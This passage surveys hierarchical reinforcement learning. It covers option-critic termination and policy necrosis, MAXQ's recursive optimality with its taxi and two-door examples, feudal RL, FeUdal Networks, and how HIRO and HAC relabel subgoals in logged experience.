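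In The Termination Critic, Harutyunyan and colleagues train each option's internal policy on the task reward, but train its termination condition only to make the option's final state predictable. They minimise the entropy of the final state, which is zero if the option always ends in the same place and grows as its endings spread over more places. In a four-rooms task whose goal moved every 20 episodes, these options mostly stopped in small, distinct regions, while options trained with a deliberation cost often stopped everywhere or nowhere. The Termination Critic also learned the task better.

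A predictable ending resembles a subgoal, but the upper level did not specify it. In a small test problem, the method tended to make the option stop in the state it visited most, as long as its initial probability of stopping there was not too low. Measuring how often an option reaches its usual stopping state would therefore show how regular the option is, which is useful to a planner, but not whether it follows instructions.

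A more recent remedy makes the penalty for stopping an option depend on the situation. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, set it to the current option's value minus that of the best alternative, or to zero if the alternative is at least as good. If the current option is worth 10 and the next best 7, the penalty is 3. The agent cannot learn the penalty by maximising its return, because any penalty lowers the return and the agent would learn to reduce it to zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train it separately to match the gap in value. In a task where a ball has to roll through a maze, they moved the goal after 250 episodes. With ten random seeds per method, their agent succeeded in 52% of the next ten episodes on average, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed penalty. In their 2025 overview of the field, Klissarov and colleagues listed a more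 general solution to option collapse as an open problem.

### Do options help because they last?

All these remedies assume that options are useful because they last for several steps. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) tested this assumption for option-critic. They started from the finding that an agent learns four-rooms tasks better with more options. More options could help by extending behaviour over more steps, but they also give the agent more separate policies to learn and leave more of the decision to the upper level.

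The 13-by-13 grid had 104 free cells, with the goal in the east doorway and the other 103 cells as starting points. There were five versions of the movement rules. In one, every move worked. In two, the agent slipped to a neighbouring cell with probability 1/3 or 1/2, and in the other two it jumped to a random cell with those probabilities. The reward was either 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere (the sparse reward) or −1 for every step (the constant cost). Agents had one, two, four or eight options and trained for 1,000 episodes, with 350 random seeds for each condition.

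For their main comparisons, Liu and Jing froze the trained agents, switched off random exploration inside the options, and calculated the exact expected number of steps to the goal, up to a limit of 1,000. Random actions during a test can make an agent perform worse, or sometimes better, than its learned policy would.

#### Stopping at every step

They then forced every option to stop after every step. If the benefit came from options lasting many steps, adding more options should have stopped helping. Under the constant cost, agents with learned termination needed 962.5, 821.4, 377.2 and 117.4 steps with one, two, four and eight options. Agents that had to stop at every step needed 963.2, 822.3, 384.4 and 122.5. The differences were all within the margin of error.

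Liu and Jing found that, late in training under the sparse reward, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options, changed it by 5% or less with four, and increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. In the neural-network versions, learned termination did not consistently raise or lower the number of steps.

Learned termination has little to contribute, and the reason is mathematical. Training moves the termination rule toward stopping an option unless continuing is worth more than choosing again. If the upper level always picks the option with the highest estimated value and the termination rule uses the same estimates, continuing can never be worth more, so the rule stops at every step. If the current option is still the best, the upper level picks it again, so the agent behaves exactly as if it had no termination rule to learn.

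The other case arises when the upper level explores, for example by adding a bonus to the value of options it has rarely tried, while the stopping rule uses the estimates without the bonus. The rule can then block the exploration. Liu and Jing construct an example in which a good option pays 1 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise, while a bad option always pays 1/2. Each option has two equally good actions, and the agent tries each action once. With probability 1/16, both trials of the good option pay nothing, which leaves it with an estimated value of 0. The agent is then in the middle of the bad option, which has an estimated value of 1/2. Whenever the upper level proposes the good option again, the stopping rule keeps the bad one running because its estimate is higher, so the agent never gets the trials that would correct its estimate of the good option.

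Each step with the bad option loses 1/4 on average, so the expected loss over T steps is at least (T − 2)/64. An agent that stops at every step loses at most about 64 ln T + 2 on the same problem. This second bound grows much more slowly than the first, which is roughly proportional to T, but the bounds guarantee that stopping at every step is better only after about 44,000 steps. This is a worst-case result. If the agent is already running the best option, blocking exploration saves it some wasted trials, and Liu and Jing also give an example of this.

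This is consistent with the interruption theorem, which shows that the rule safely improves a policy over options when that policy is fixed and the true values are known. A learning agent has only estimates of those values, and its policy over options changes as the estimates change, so the same rule can preserve a mistake during learning.

#### Policy necrosis

Long-lasting options did not explain why having more options helped, so Liu and Jing examined the options' internal policies. They found that an option's policy often settled permanently, in some state, on an action that no optimal policy would take there. They call this policy necrosis.

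The cause is how the original algorithm turns preferences into probabilities. It divides each preference by a temperature of 0.001, which, combined with the original learning rate of 0.25, in effect multiplies every advantage by 250. An advantage of 0.008 for the first action the agent tries raises that action's probability from 1/4 to about 0.7, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 0.999. The agent then almost never tries the other actions, and the update for the chosen action shrinks almost to zero. The estimates behind that first advantage are almost uninformative so early in training, so which action the agent settles on is close to arbitrary.

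To test this explanation, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes and then continued training two copies of each. One copy continued as before, while the other took a random action inside its options 10% of the time. Nothing else about the learning rule changed, and neither copy took these random actions in the final test. With a single option, the expected number of steps fell from 306.7 to 55.4, and the agent improved on all 350 seeds. The table gives these results for the sparse reward, averaged over the five movement rules. Its last column shows agents without the added exploration on the constant-cost task, with random jumps at probability 1/2.

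| Number of options | Steps without lower-level exploration | Steps with exploration restored | States where every option fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 59.0% |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 36.5% |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 15.5% |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 3.9% |

One option with exploration did about as well as eight without it. The average option was necrotic, meaning it failed, in about 59% of states whether there was one option or eight. But the eight options did not all fail in the same states, so the share of states in which every option failed fell from 59% to 4%, and performance improved as it fell. If the failures had been fully independent, that share would have been 1.5% with eight options and about 4% with six.

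More options also gave the upper level more chances to choose badly. With eight options, it picked a necrotic one in 43% of states even though a working one was available. Once exploration had repaired the internal policies, extra options mostly hurt performance. Under the constant cost, agents that had explored from the start and ended their option at every step needed 36.5 steps with one option and 85.0 with eight, because they had to spread the same experience over more policies and choose among them.

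The extreme temperature is only part of the explanation. In a continuous version of the task with momentum, the temperature was 500 times higher. A neural-network agent with one option still took 970 steps on average, close to the limit. Random actions inside the option reduced this to 250, and a reward for keeping the policy varied reduced it to 156. These tests used 50 seeds.

#### What remains of the case for options

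For option-critic on these tasks, more options helped by providing spare policies, and temporal abstraction did not reliably help. The lack of a spare policy may also partly explain why flat agents lost in the original comparison, since Bacon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.001 for them too, and their only policy may have got stuck.

Liu and Jing prove that, for a class of learning algorithms, an agent that ends its current option at every step behaves exactly like a flat agent whose actions are pairs of an option and a move. The agent's nominal upper level makes no choice that lasts longer than one step, so a person who took over that level would choose among policies at each step but gain no control over a longer plan.

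These findings do not cover other uses of options. The planner in the four-rooms example gained speed because it could predict where a long option would end, and that gain does not depend on learning when to stop. The proof covers only termination rules that maximise the task reward. Deliberation costs and the Termination Critic change that objective, and Liu and Jing do not determine whether either can be shown to help. The hopping robot's success with the slippery blocks does not resolve the question, because the agents with options had two policies and the others had one.

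*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) provides some evidence for temporal abstraction from a different kind of system, a controller that acts on the internal activity of a fixed sequence model. The controller had the highest success rate at the start of training and kept improving, while the methods it was compared with failed to build on their early successes. The paper concludes that temporal abstraction helped the agent both find good behaviour and reinforce it. Liu and Jing propose a demanding test for such claims, which is to repair any fault in the simpler learner first and then check whether the added structure still helps.

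## When every subtask is done well and the whole is not

Option-critic trains every option on the reward for the whole task, so no option has a goal of its own. Many other designs give each subtask its own goal and train the lower level to reach it. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) worked out what training a lower level this way leaves out. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and a learning algorithm finds a policy for each one. The programmer specifies when each subtask ends, which actions or further subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each way it can end.

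### How MAXQ divides up the value of a task

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked places and wants to go to one of the four. Every action has a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger earns an extra 20. The whole task, Root, has two subtasks, Get and Put. Get fetches the passenger and Put delivers her. Both call a third subtask, Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given place. A task is the parent of the subtasks it calls, and they are its children.

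The value of calling child a in state s, as part of task i, is

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects to collect while the child runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the reward it expects to collect while finishing task i after the child ends. The child's value is a sum of the same form, so the equation applies at each level down to single moves, whose value is their immediate reward.

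Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, and her destination is seven moves from where she is waiting. The best policy for Root calls Get, which calls Navigate, which moves the taxi north.

| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V(North) | the move to the passenger | −1 |
| C(Navigate, North) | the rest of the drive to her, which is nothing | 0 |
| C(Get, Navigate) | picking her up | −1 |
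| C(Root, Get) | seven moves, setting her down and the reward of 20 | 12 |
| V(Root) | the whole task | 10 |

Each completion function counts only the reward earned before its own task ends. The 12 is part of Root's completion function, so it can affect the choice between Get and Put but not the choice between north and east inside Navigate. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) includes a third term in the full value of a choice, the exit value, which covers all the reward that comes after the current subtask ends. Without pseudo-rewards, MAXQ ignores the exit value when it chooses actions within a subtask.

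### Why designers accept a weaker standard

A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward that the hierarchy allows. Dietterich proved that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a policy that meets a weaker standard, recursive optimality. This standard requires each subtask's policy to be optimal for that subtask alone, given the policies of its child subtasks.

The weaker standard is attractive because the agent can solve a subtask without knowing why the parent called it. Navigate needs only the taxi's position and its target, so Get and Put can share one solution. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* points out that people can decide how to walk from the bedroom to the kitchen without thinking about where their car is. In the taxi task, a flat agent stores 3,000 values. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the whole state, but only 632 if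 each one ignores what is irrelevant to it. In a version of the task with unreliable steering, MAXQ learned more slowly than the flat agent when subtasks used the whole state, but much faster when they ignored the irrelevant parts. Dividing the task into subtasks was therefore not enough by itself to speed up learning.

A hierarchical policy can save more storage on bigger problems. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) built a taxi task on a simplified map of downtown Vancouver with 61 intersections. They estimated that a flat policy would take about 1.4 million bytes to store, while the hierarchical one took about 19,000.

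### The nearer door

Dietterich shows a drawback of recursive optimality with a robot that must leave a room with two doors and reach a goal in the next room. Each move has a reward of -1. One subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the first room by either door, with a pseudo-reward of 0 in both cases. The other subtask takes it to the goal, which is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door.

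Suppose the robot starts 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower. The best policy for Exit takes the lower door, and the whole journey takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves. Leaving by the upper door would have taken 4 + 2 = 6. The robot reaches its subgoal in the fewest possible moves and then takes the shortest path to the goal, yet the journey is two moves longer than necessary. The same problem occurs wherever the upper door is farther away than the lower one by less than four moves. From this start, a robot that chose its door by tossing a coin would do better, averaging 7 moves.

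An instruction to leave the room would count as safe in the sense used for the wedding traveller's plan, because the robot can reach the goal from either door. The choice of door affects only how efficiently it gets there. An upper level that checks whether its plan can still succeed would therefore detect no problem.

Marthi and colleagues observed a similar loss in a learning experiment. The learner controlled a taxi and chose between two passengers who differed in generosity, with new passengers appearing after each trip. A good choice depends partly on where the trip will leave the taxi. The recursively optimal learner took generous passengers to remote places slightly too often, because the subtask of serving a passenger ended at drop-off.

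### Putting a price on each outcome

Pseudo-rewards can correct the robot's choice. If the programmer sets them to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower, Exit is worth −6 through the upper door and −8 through the lower, so its best policy now takes the upper door. Only the difference between the two pseudo-rewards matters, so 0 and −4 would work as well. With the right pseudo-rewards, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal, provided the subtask may use every basic action.

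MAXQ's learning algorithm keeps two completion functions for each subtask so that these pseudo-rewards don't distort decisions in the parent task. One includes the pseudo-rewards and determines what the agent does within the subtask. The other includes only real rewards, and the parent task uses it to estimate the reward from calling the subtask.

But −2 and −6 are the values of the two doors under the best policy for the whole task. A programmer who knows such values has solved much of the problem the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses at these values, solves all the subtasks, and uses the solution to revise the guesses. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole hierarchy repeatedly and is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

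In practice, Dietterich used a pseudo-reward of 0 for successful endings and a large penalty, such as −100, for all others. This worked well on the test problems, but it treats all successful endings as equally good. A programmer can also define several copies of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards and let the learning algorithm choose among them. With one copy for each door, the parent task would choose the door. The traveller had to split "get to the station" into going by taxi and going by bus in much the same way.

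*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) includes this choice in a general definition of a subtask. Each subtask has an exit reward. With options, for example, this reward can be the parent's value for the state where the subtask ends, and when the subtask is simply to reach a given goal, it can be zero. Setting it to zero at both doors produces the robot's mistake.

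### Two reasonable subtasks that never finish

Programmers can also make mistakes about when a subtask should end. Suppose the robot can now move west as well, and the programmer defines the second room's subtask by analogy with the first, so that it succeeds when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. The best policy for this subtask heads for the goal, the upper door or the lower door, whichever is nearest. From all but a few squares near the goal, that is a door. The robot goes back to the first room, where Exit sends it into the second room again, and the cycle repeats forever.

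Both subtasks succeed every time, but Dietterich notes that from most starting points the parent can't construct a policy that avoids the loop. The remedy is to count the second room's subtask as successful only if it reaches the goal. The error is easy to see with two rooms, but Dietterich warns that such errors are hard to avoid in more complex problems.

This kind of failure nearly occurred in a larger maze of corridors and intersections. Dietterich had to specify that the subtask of leaving a corridor succeeds only at a different intersection from the one where the robot entered. Otherwise the quickest way to leave would have been to take one step back. An earlier method by Parr and Russell did not need this condition, because it learned the policy for each part from its effect on the whole task, and stepping back did not bring the robot closer to the final goal.

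### The general argument

These cases are instances of an argument that does not depend on mazes or taxis:

1. An agent can complete a subtask in several ways, and they have different consequences for the rest of the task.
2. A measure of success that ignores the subtask's context leaves out some of those consequences.
3. A perfect optimiser of that measure chooses whatever scores highest on it, and the omitted consequences have no effect on the choice.
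4. If the omitted consequences favour another choice by more than the measure favours this one, the agent does the subtask perfectly and the whole task worse than it could have.

In the robot example, the lower door is better by 2 moves on the measure, but the upper door is better by 4 on the consequences the measure omits, so the robot loses 2 moves overall by taking the lower door. Training it to leave the room more efficiently would not reduce this loss, because the wrong door would still score better on the measure.

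The argument shows that the loss is possible, not that it is common or large. There is no loss if every way of completing a subtask leaves the agent in the same state and has the same effect on everything outside the subtask. Dietterich suggests that earlier researchers overlooked the problem because their subtasks had only one possible end state. But endings that look alike may still differ in ways that matter later. Marthi and colleagues point out that once the taxi has a fuel gauge, different routes to the same place lead to different end states, because they leave different amounts of fuel. The traveller's arrivals at the station with €25 and €37 differ in the same way.

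The upper level also cannot always correct the problem by interrupting. If Exit is the only subtask available in the first room, the upper level will choose Exit again even if it chooses after every move. Liu and Jing prove that, with the lower policies held fixed, choosing again at every step is at least as good as waiting if the hierarchy has two levels and the upper policy is already optimal for its original schedule. For deeper hierarchies, the proof needs a further condition because lower subtasks may optimise different rewards from the tasks above them. Liu and Jing give a counterexample in which that condition fails and choosing again makes the result worse.

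### Whether more context solves the problem

An obvious reply to the argument is to give the lower level more information about the task. If Exit took the goal's location into account, it could choose the right door. Brochu and colleagues note that a programmer can do this selectively in MAXQ by passing the relevant facts to a subtask as parameters, although it may be hard to identify which facts are relevant.

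Dietterich objects that this gives up the reuse that made the subtask useful. If the goal could be in any of 25 squares, Exit would need up to 25 times as many values, and the agent would have to learn what to do for each goal. In general, a hierarchically optimal solution to a subtask may depend on the entire state. With pseudo-rewards of zero, Exit may be suboptimal for every goal, but the agent can reuse it for all of them.

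Dietterich suggests a compromise in which the agent updates each pseudo-reward to match the parent's value for the state where the subtask ended. But if the subtask ignores part of the state, the pseudo-reward can only be an average over the situations the subtask does not distinguish. Suppose the goal is near the lower door instead half the time, which swaps the doors' values of −2 and −6. Both doors then have an average pseudo-reward of −4, and the robot goes back to taking the nearer one.

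A related difficulty arises in another version of the taxi task, where running out of fuel incurs a penalty of 20 and ends the trip. Because the penalty arrives during a drive, Navigate can't predict it without the fuel level, even though it seems natural for Root to decide when to refuel and for Navigate to ignore the fuel level. In Dietterich's solution, the programmer assigns this penalty to Root and only the ordinary penalty for each move to Navigate. This works because every move uses the same amount of fuel. If the taxi could save time by burning more fuel, a policy trained only on Navigate's share of the reward would always do so.

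Dietterich concluded that hierarchical optimality trades off directly against compact, reusable subtasks. Later work made the trade-off less severe. In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) reported that their agents could ignore much of the state and still be hierarchically optimal on two variants of the taxi task, and could transfer skills between problems.

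Marthi and colleagues went further by having the parent pass its child a value for each state where the child might end. The child combines these values with its own predictions of where each choice leads. The parent can leave out any variable that the child's choices do not affect, if that variable contributes separately to later rewards. For example, a taxi driver who owns shares doesn't need to follow the stock market to choose a route, even though share prices affect how well off she will be at the end of the day.

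Sometimes a few variables can replace many. Suppose tolls depend on traffic, and traffic changes every minute. A longer trip then affects the tolls on all later trips. The parent can predict traffic and pass down a value for each combination of finishing time and place, so the child doesn't have to model traffic. In an experiment with such tolls, the agent learned much faster with this summary than without it.

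This answers the objection about cost well, but it requires the parent to have a value for every relevant outcome. In these experiments, the parent learned its values from experience of the whole task. A person delegating a subtask would have to supply comparable information, such as how much a ten-minute delay is worth in fuel, for every side effect that matters.

A compact summary is not always possible either. Marthi and colleagues describe a taxi approaching a fork between a slow, safe road and a fast road past cliffs. If traffic is light, the taxi should take the safe road. If traffic builds up before the fork, the fast road may be worth the risk because it improves the chance of avoiding a toll. The arrival time now depends on the choice at the fork, which depends on the traffic, so the child has to take traffic into account after all. Marthi and colleagues found no exact way to keep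 the child's predictions compact in such cases and proposed approximating them with a few typical situations, such as not being in a hurry now but being in one at the fork.

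## Feudal reinforcement learning and whether workers reach their subgoals

In feudal reinforcement learning, a manager gives a worker only a subgoal and a reward for reaching it, whereas Marthi and colleagues had the parent task pass down a value for every state where the child might end. The manager learns which subgoals to set while the worker learns how to reach them, so programmers don't have to define every subtask by hand, which MAXQ requires. But the manager may set subgoals that the worker cannot reach, and some training methods make these failures hard for the manager to detect.

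### Reward hiding and information hiding

Dayan and Hinton modelled their design on a feudal estate. Every manager fully controls the rewards of the level below and depends on the level above for its own. Under their first principle, reward hiding, a worker earns its reward if and only if it reaches its subgoal, whether or not that helps the manager.

Their second principle, information hiding, limits what each level can observe. A worker doesn't observe the task its manager received from above, and a manager doesn't observe the choices its worker makes to carry out a command. The manager describes the world only as finely as its own commands require, but it still needs to detect whether the worker satisfied the command and at what cost.

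At the start of training, a command is an extra input that means nothing to the worker. The worker learns from its rewards how to act when it receives that input. Dayan and Hinton equate a command's meaning with how it influences the worker's choices, so "go east" means going east only once training has produced that behaviour.

### The maze

Dayan and Hinton tested the design on a maze with a hidden goal. The maze in their illustration has 64 squares. The top level covers the whole maze, the next divides it into four quarters, the next divides each quarter into four blocks, and the lowest divides each block into four squares. Managers at the middle levels have five commands. Four send the agent north, south, east or west into the next region of the same size, and the fifth tells it to search for the goal within its current region. The top level can only command a search, because there is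 no other region to move to, and the lowest level can only move.

Suppose the agent is in a block on the eastern edge of the top left quarter, and the command for the quarter is to go east. The quarter's manager passes "east" to the block's manager, which moves the agent square by square until it crosses the boundary. The agent enters a new block and a new quarter at once, which completes the command at both levels.

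After a move, each level at which the agent has entered a new region updates its estimate of how good its command was, using the length of the path at that level, but only if all the levels below carried out their own commands. If the quarter's manager commands "east" but the untrained manager of the block lets the agent leave to the south, this restriction stops the quarter's manager from recording the result under "east". The estimates therefore describe what a command is worth when the levels below obey. Some commands can never be completed, such as searching for the goal in the wrong region, so the system needs a time-out to end them.

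In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was at first slower than Q-learning, a standard non-hierarchical method that estimates the return from each action. It wasted many early moves by not carrying out commands from above. Later it found the goal much faster, because a manager could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze to explore. Tests on mazes of different sizes suggested that this advantage appears sooner in harder tasks. Dayan and Hinton put little effort into tuning either method and advised caution in interpreting the results.

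Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old place, but after that it explored efficiently because its lower levels could already get around the maze. These levels had learned moves that the first task never required, such as crossing between two quarters that were not on the way to the goal. The drawback is that workers have to learn every subtask their manager might set, including useless ones. Dayan and Hinton therefore expected the design to suit environments where tasks change.

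The learned policy also had flaws. In one square, the agent went north although south was better, because of how the regions divided the maze. This is the same kind of loss as in the two-door maze, where the robot left by the nearer door.

### Whether a worker should bypass its manager

Dayan and Hinton raise an objection to their own design. A worker with access to the task above its manager's could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager, as in the taxi driver's detour to the suburban stop. They reply that, taken to its conclusion, such access would give every worker a state space as large as the whole problem's, and the hierarchy would save nothing.

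The reply concerns the difficulty of learning, not whether the worker would sometimes be right to bypass the manager. Marthi and colleagues later showed that a worker can often make do with a compact summary of the higher task. But bypassing is also a problem for anyone who wants to keep control of the upper level. If the worker follows a subgoal only when it agrees with the worker's own estimate of the higher goal, changing the subgoal may not change the worker's behavior.

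A more serious problem, according to Dayan and Hinton, is that a coarse description may leave out facts that determine what happens next. For example, if a wall runs through a region, whether the agent can leave to the east depends on which side of the wall it is on, but a manager that registers only the region cannot tell which side that is. This can make the task unsolvable at the higher level. They suggested combining their system with a method that detects such cases and divides the region more finely.

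### Directions instead of places

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to neural networks that play video games from images. The manager learns its own description of the game's state, a list of numbers, instead of using regions that someone has marked out. It sets subgoals as directions in which that description should change. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can more reliably shift the state in a given direction than reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many situations, for example, whenever a submarine has to come up for air.

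The worker's pseudo-reward at time t measures how well the recent changes in the state match the directions it received:

r_t = (1/c) Σ_{i=1}^{c} cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i})

Here s is the manager's description of the state, g is a direction, and c is the number of steps the manager looks ahead, which was 10 in the experiments. The cosine is 1 if the state moved exactly in direction g, 0 if it moved at right angles to g, and −1 if it moved the opposite way. A movement 60 degrees away from g scores 0.5.

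Dayan and Hinton would have trained the worker on this pseudo-reward alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues add it to the reward from the game, so the worker maximises R + αR^I, where R is the return from the game, R^I is the return from the pseudo-reward, and α sets how much the pseudo-reward counts. Suppose the worker could gain 1 point in the game by leaving the set direction, at a loss of 0.8 in pseudo-reward. If α is 0.5, the loss counts for 0.4 and the worker leaves the direction, but if α is 2, the loss counts for 1.6 and the worker follows it.

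This relaxes reward hiding in both directions. A worker that misses its subgoal but helps win the game still receives some reward, and one that follows a harmful direction loses some. But a missed subgoal no longer necessarily means that the worker lacked the skill to follow the direction, since it may have found something more rewarding to do.

The manager learns from the game's reward alone, using the rule

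∇g_t = A_t ∇_θ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ))

where θ stands for the manager's adjustable parameters and A_t is how much better the return was than the manager expected. After a better result than expected, training turns the manager's output towards the direction in which the state actually moved. After a worse one, it turns the output away from that direction. The direction that the manager originally set matters only as the starting point for this adjustment.

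Suppose the manager sets "east", the worker goes south and the score jumps. The manager then becomes more likely to set "south" in that situation. This makes sense if the worker goes south when the manager sets "south", and Vezhnevets and colleagues derive the rule from that assumption. They model the worker's movement as scattered around the direction it received, and they argue that the pseudo-reward makes this model more accurate as training continues. If the worker never learned to follow directions, the manager could still learn which movements are good, but the directions it set would have little effect on the worker's movement.

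Vezhnevets and colleagues chose not to train the whole network at once on the game's reward, because that would have turned the manager's outputs into internal variables with no meaning as goals. They also built the worker so that it could not learn to ignore the manager's output completely. But a subgoal can influence a worker's actions even if the worker doesn't reach it.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" looked for evidence that the manager's directions had meaning in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare. For each direction, it found the later moment in the same game when the state had changed most nearly in that direction. A few moments came up repeatedly, and they corresponded to useful waypoints in the first room. This suggests that the manager's subgoals were consistent, but it doesn't show whether the worker reached them, because even the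 best match among later moments may be poor.

### Why training both levels together is unstable

A manager learns by observing what follows from its subgoals, but the result of a given subgoal changes as the worker learns. A robot told to walk four metres east may stumble north early in training and walk east later. The manager's early experience is then misleading about what the subgoal does. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. The worker's random exploration adds to it, because the same subgoal can lead to different places even when the worker has learned nothing new.

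Learning is still possible in principle despite this problem. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) summarises a proof by Carvalho, Melo and Santos that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy. As the worker's policy settles, so does the manager's environment, and Q-learning can cope with a changing environment that eventually settles. However, the proof concerns long-run convergence, and a robot may not have that long to learn.

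Discarding old experience whenever the worker changes avoids the problem, but it is wasteful. Efficient learning methods usually keep a log of past transitions and train on it repeatedly. To train the manager on this log, they have to account for entries that an earlier version of the worker produced.

### One logged transition, relabelled in two ways

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) solved this by changing the subgoals recorded in the log. In its system, HIRO, a subgoal is a desired change in the robot's position and joint angles. The worker's pseudo-reward is the negative of the distance between the robot's state and the target, so the worker gets useful feedback from the start.

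Suppose the manager gave an early version of the worker the subgoal of moving 4 metres east, and five steps later the worker was 1 metre east and 3 metres north of where it began. The worker has since improved and now moves in the direction of its subgoal, but covers only half the distance. HIRO looks for the subgoal that would make the current worker act as the earlier one did. It compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the worker's actual change in position, and eight random variations on that change. For each, it sums the squared differences between the recorded actions and those the current worker would take. The following calculation simplifies this by treating the five steps as one movement and showing only three candidates.

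| Candidate subgoal | What today's worker would do | Squared difference from the recorded movement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m east (the original) | 2 m east | 1² + 3² = 10 |
| 1 m east, 3 m north (the actual change) | 0.5 m east, 1.5 m north | 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5 |
| 2 m east, 5 m north | 1 m east, 2.5 m north | 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 |

HIRO picks the third candidate. The manager then trains on the record as though it had set that subgoal, with the final position and task reward unchanged.

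*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which uses a simpler substitution, replacing the subgoal in the manager's records with the place the worker reached. If the worker moved 1 metre east and 3 metres north, the record shows that as the subgoal. The manager can therefore learn as if its worker already reached every subgoal, and its records stay valid however much the worker changes. A second substitution treats a place the agent reached as if it had been the goal of the whole task. This gives every level some examples of success even when the agent has never reached the real goal.

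HAC's manager would then have no reason to avoid subgoals that are too far away. It would never learn their true value, because it would train only on places the worker had reached, and it might overestimate them. Levy and colleagues therefore test a fraction of the subgoals. During a test, the worker has to follow its current policy without random exploration. If it misses, the manager gets a record with the original subgoal and a penalty equal to the number of steps allowed. The same walk can thus produce four different records:

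| Record | Subgoal | Place reached | Manager's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 4 m east | 1 m east, 3 m north | reward from the task |
| HIRO | 2 m east, 5 m north | 1 m east, 3 m north | reward from the task |
| HAC, after substitution | 1 m east, 3 m north | 1 m east, 3 m north | −1, as the final goal is still ahead |
| HAC, if this was a test | 4 m east | 1 m east, 3 m north | −5 |

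HIRO was a large advance on earlier methods. Nachum and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". In Ant Maze, the robot walks through a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it has to go around a block and push it aside, because walking straight ahead would jam the block in its path. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. HIRO's best policies from 10 million steps of training succeeded in 99%, 92% and 66% of attempts respectively. A version with the main features of FeUdal Networks never succeeded on any of the three tasks. Nachum and colleagues had to rebuild those features because the original code was not available. Their tasks also gave the robot its exact position, whereas the original had worked from images.

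HIRO still did quite well without relabelling, and the benefit of relabelling was clear mainly in the two harder tasks, Ant Push and Ant Fall. Training the worker first and then freezing it removes the instability altogether. This worked better than relabelling in a simple apple-collecting task, but worse in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker had to learn new movements as it reached new places.

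In HAC's tests, agents with three levels did better than agents with two, and both did better than flat agents. HAC also beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, but neither method is better in general. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that HIRO's relabelling did better than HAC's in a U-shaped ant maze, and that agents using either kind learned faster than an agent without relabelling.

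### How relabelling hides missed subgoals

In the original log, the worker was told to go east but went mostly north. HAC's substituted record doesn't show this mismatch. HIRO's record still shows a gap between the subgoal and the result, which correctly reflects the current worker's tendency to stop halfway. But the miss no longer affects the manager's estimate for "4 metres east", because the record now contains a different subgoal.

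HAC's tests restore some of the failures to the records, but tests are much rarer than substituted records. For example, the manager might consider a subgoal that a perfect worker could reach in time but the current one usually can't. If the substituted records, from occasions when the worker got there by chance, give this subgoal a value of −2, failed tests give it −5, and there are nine substituted records for every failed test, the average is −2.3. The manager will then prefer this subgoal to one worth −3 that the worker always reaches.

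Levy and colleagues intended tests to have only a mild effect on subgoals the worker can't yet reach, because the worker may soon learn to reach them and the manager should not stop choosing them too early. The agent did worse when they penalised every miss, including those due to random exploration, and also when they used no tests. The design therefore depends on the worker improving. If a subgoal stays out of reach because of a narrow gap or a missing skill, the manager may keep choosing it for a long time.

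HAC's substitution also assumes that the manager's reward does not depend on how the worker got to the subgoal. *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives the example of two policies that reach the same place but collect rewards of 1 and 10 on the way. Replacing the subgoal with the place reached treats the two policies as equal. In the taxi example, this manager could not learn about the expensive toll road. Levy and colleagues state this assumption, and it holds for their tasks, where the only aim is to reach a goal in few steps.

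Liu and Jing also measured how often HIRO-style relabelling changes the subgoal. In 16 trained agents, only 27.9% of the relabelled records they examined kept the subgoal the manager had set. The rest were used to train the manager's estimate for a different subgoal. Measuring how often a worker reaches the subgoals it is given therefore requires the log from before relabelling.

### Making the manager learn from failure

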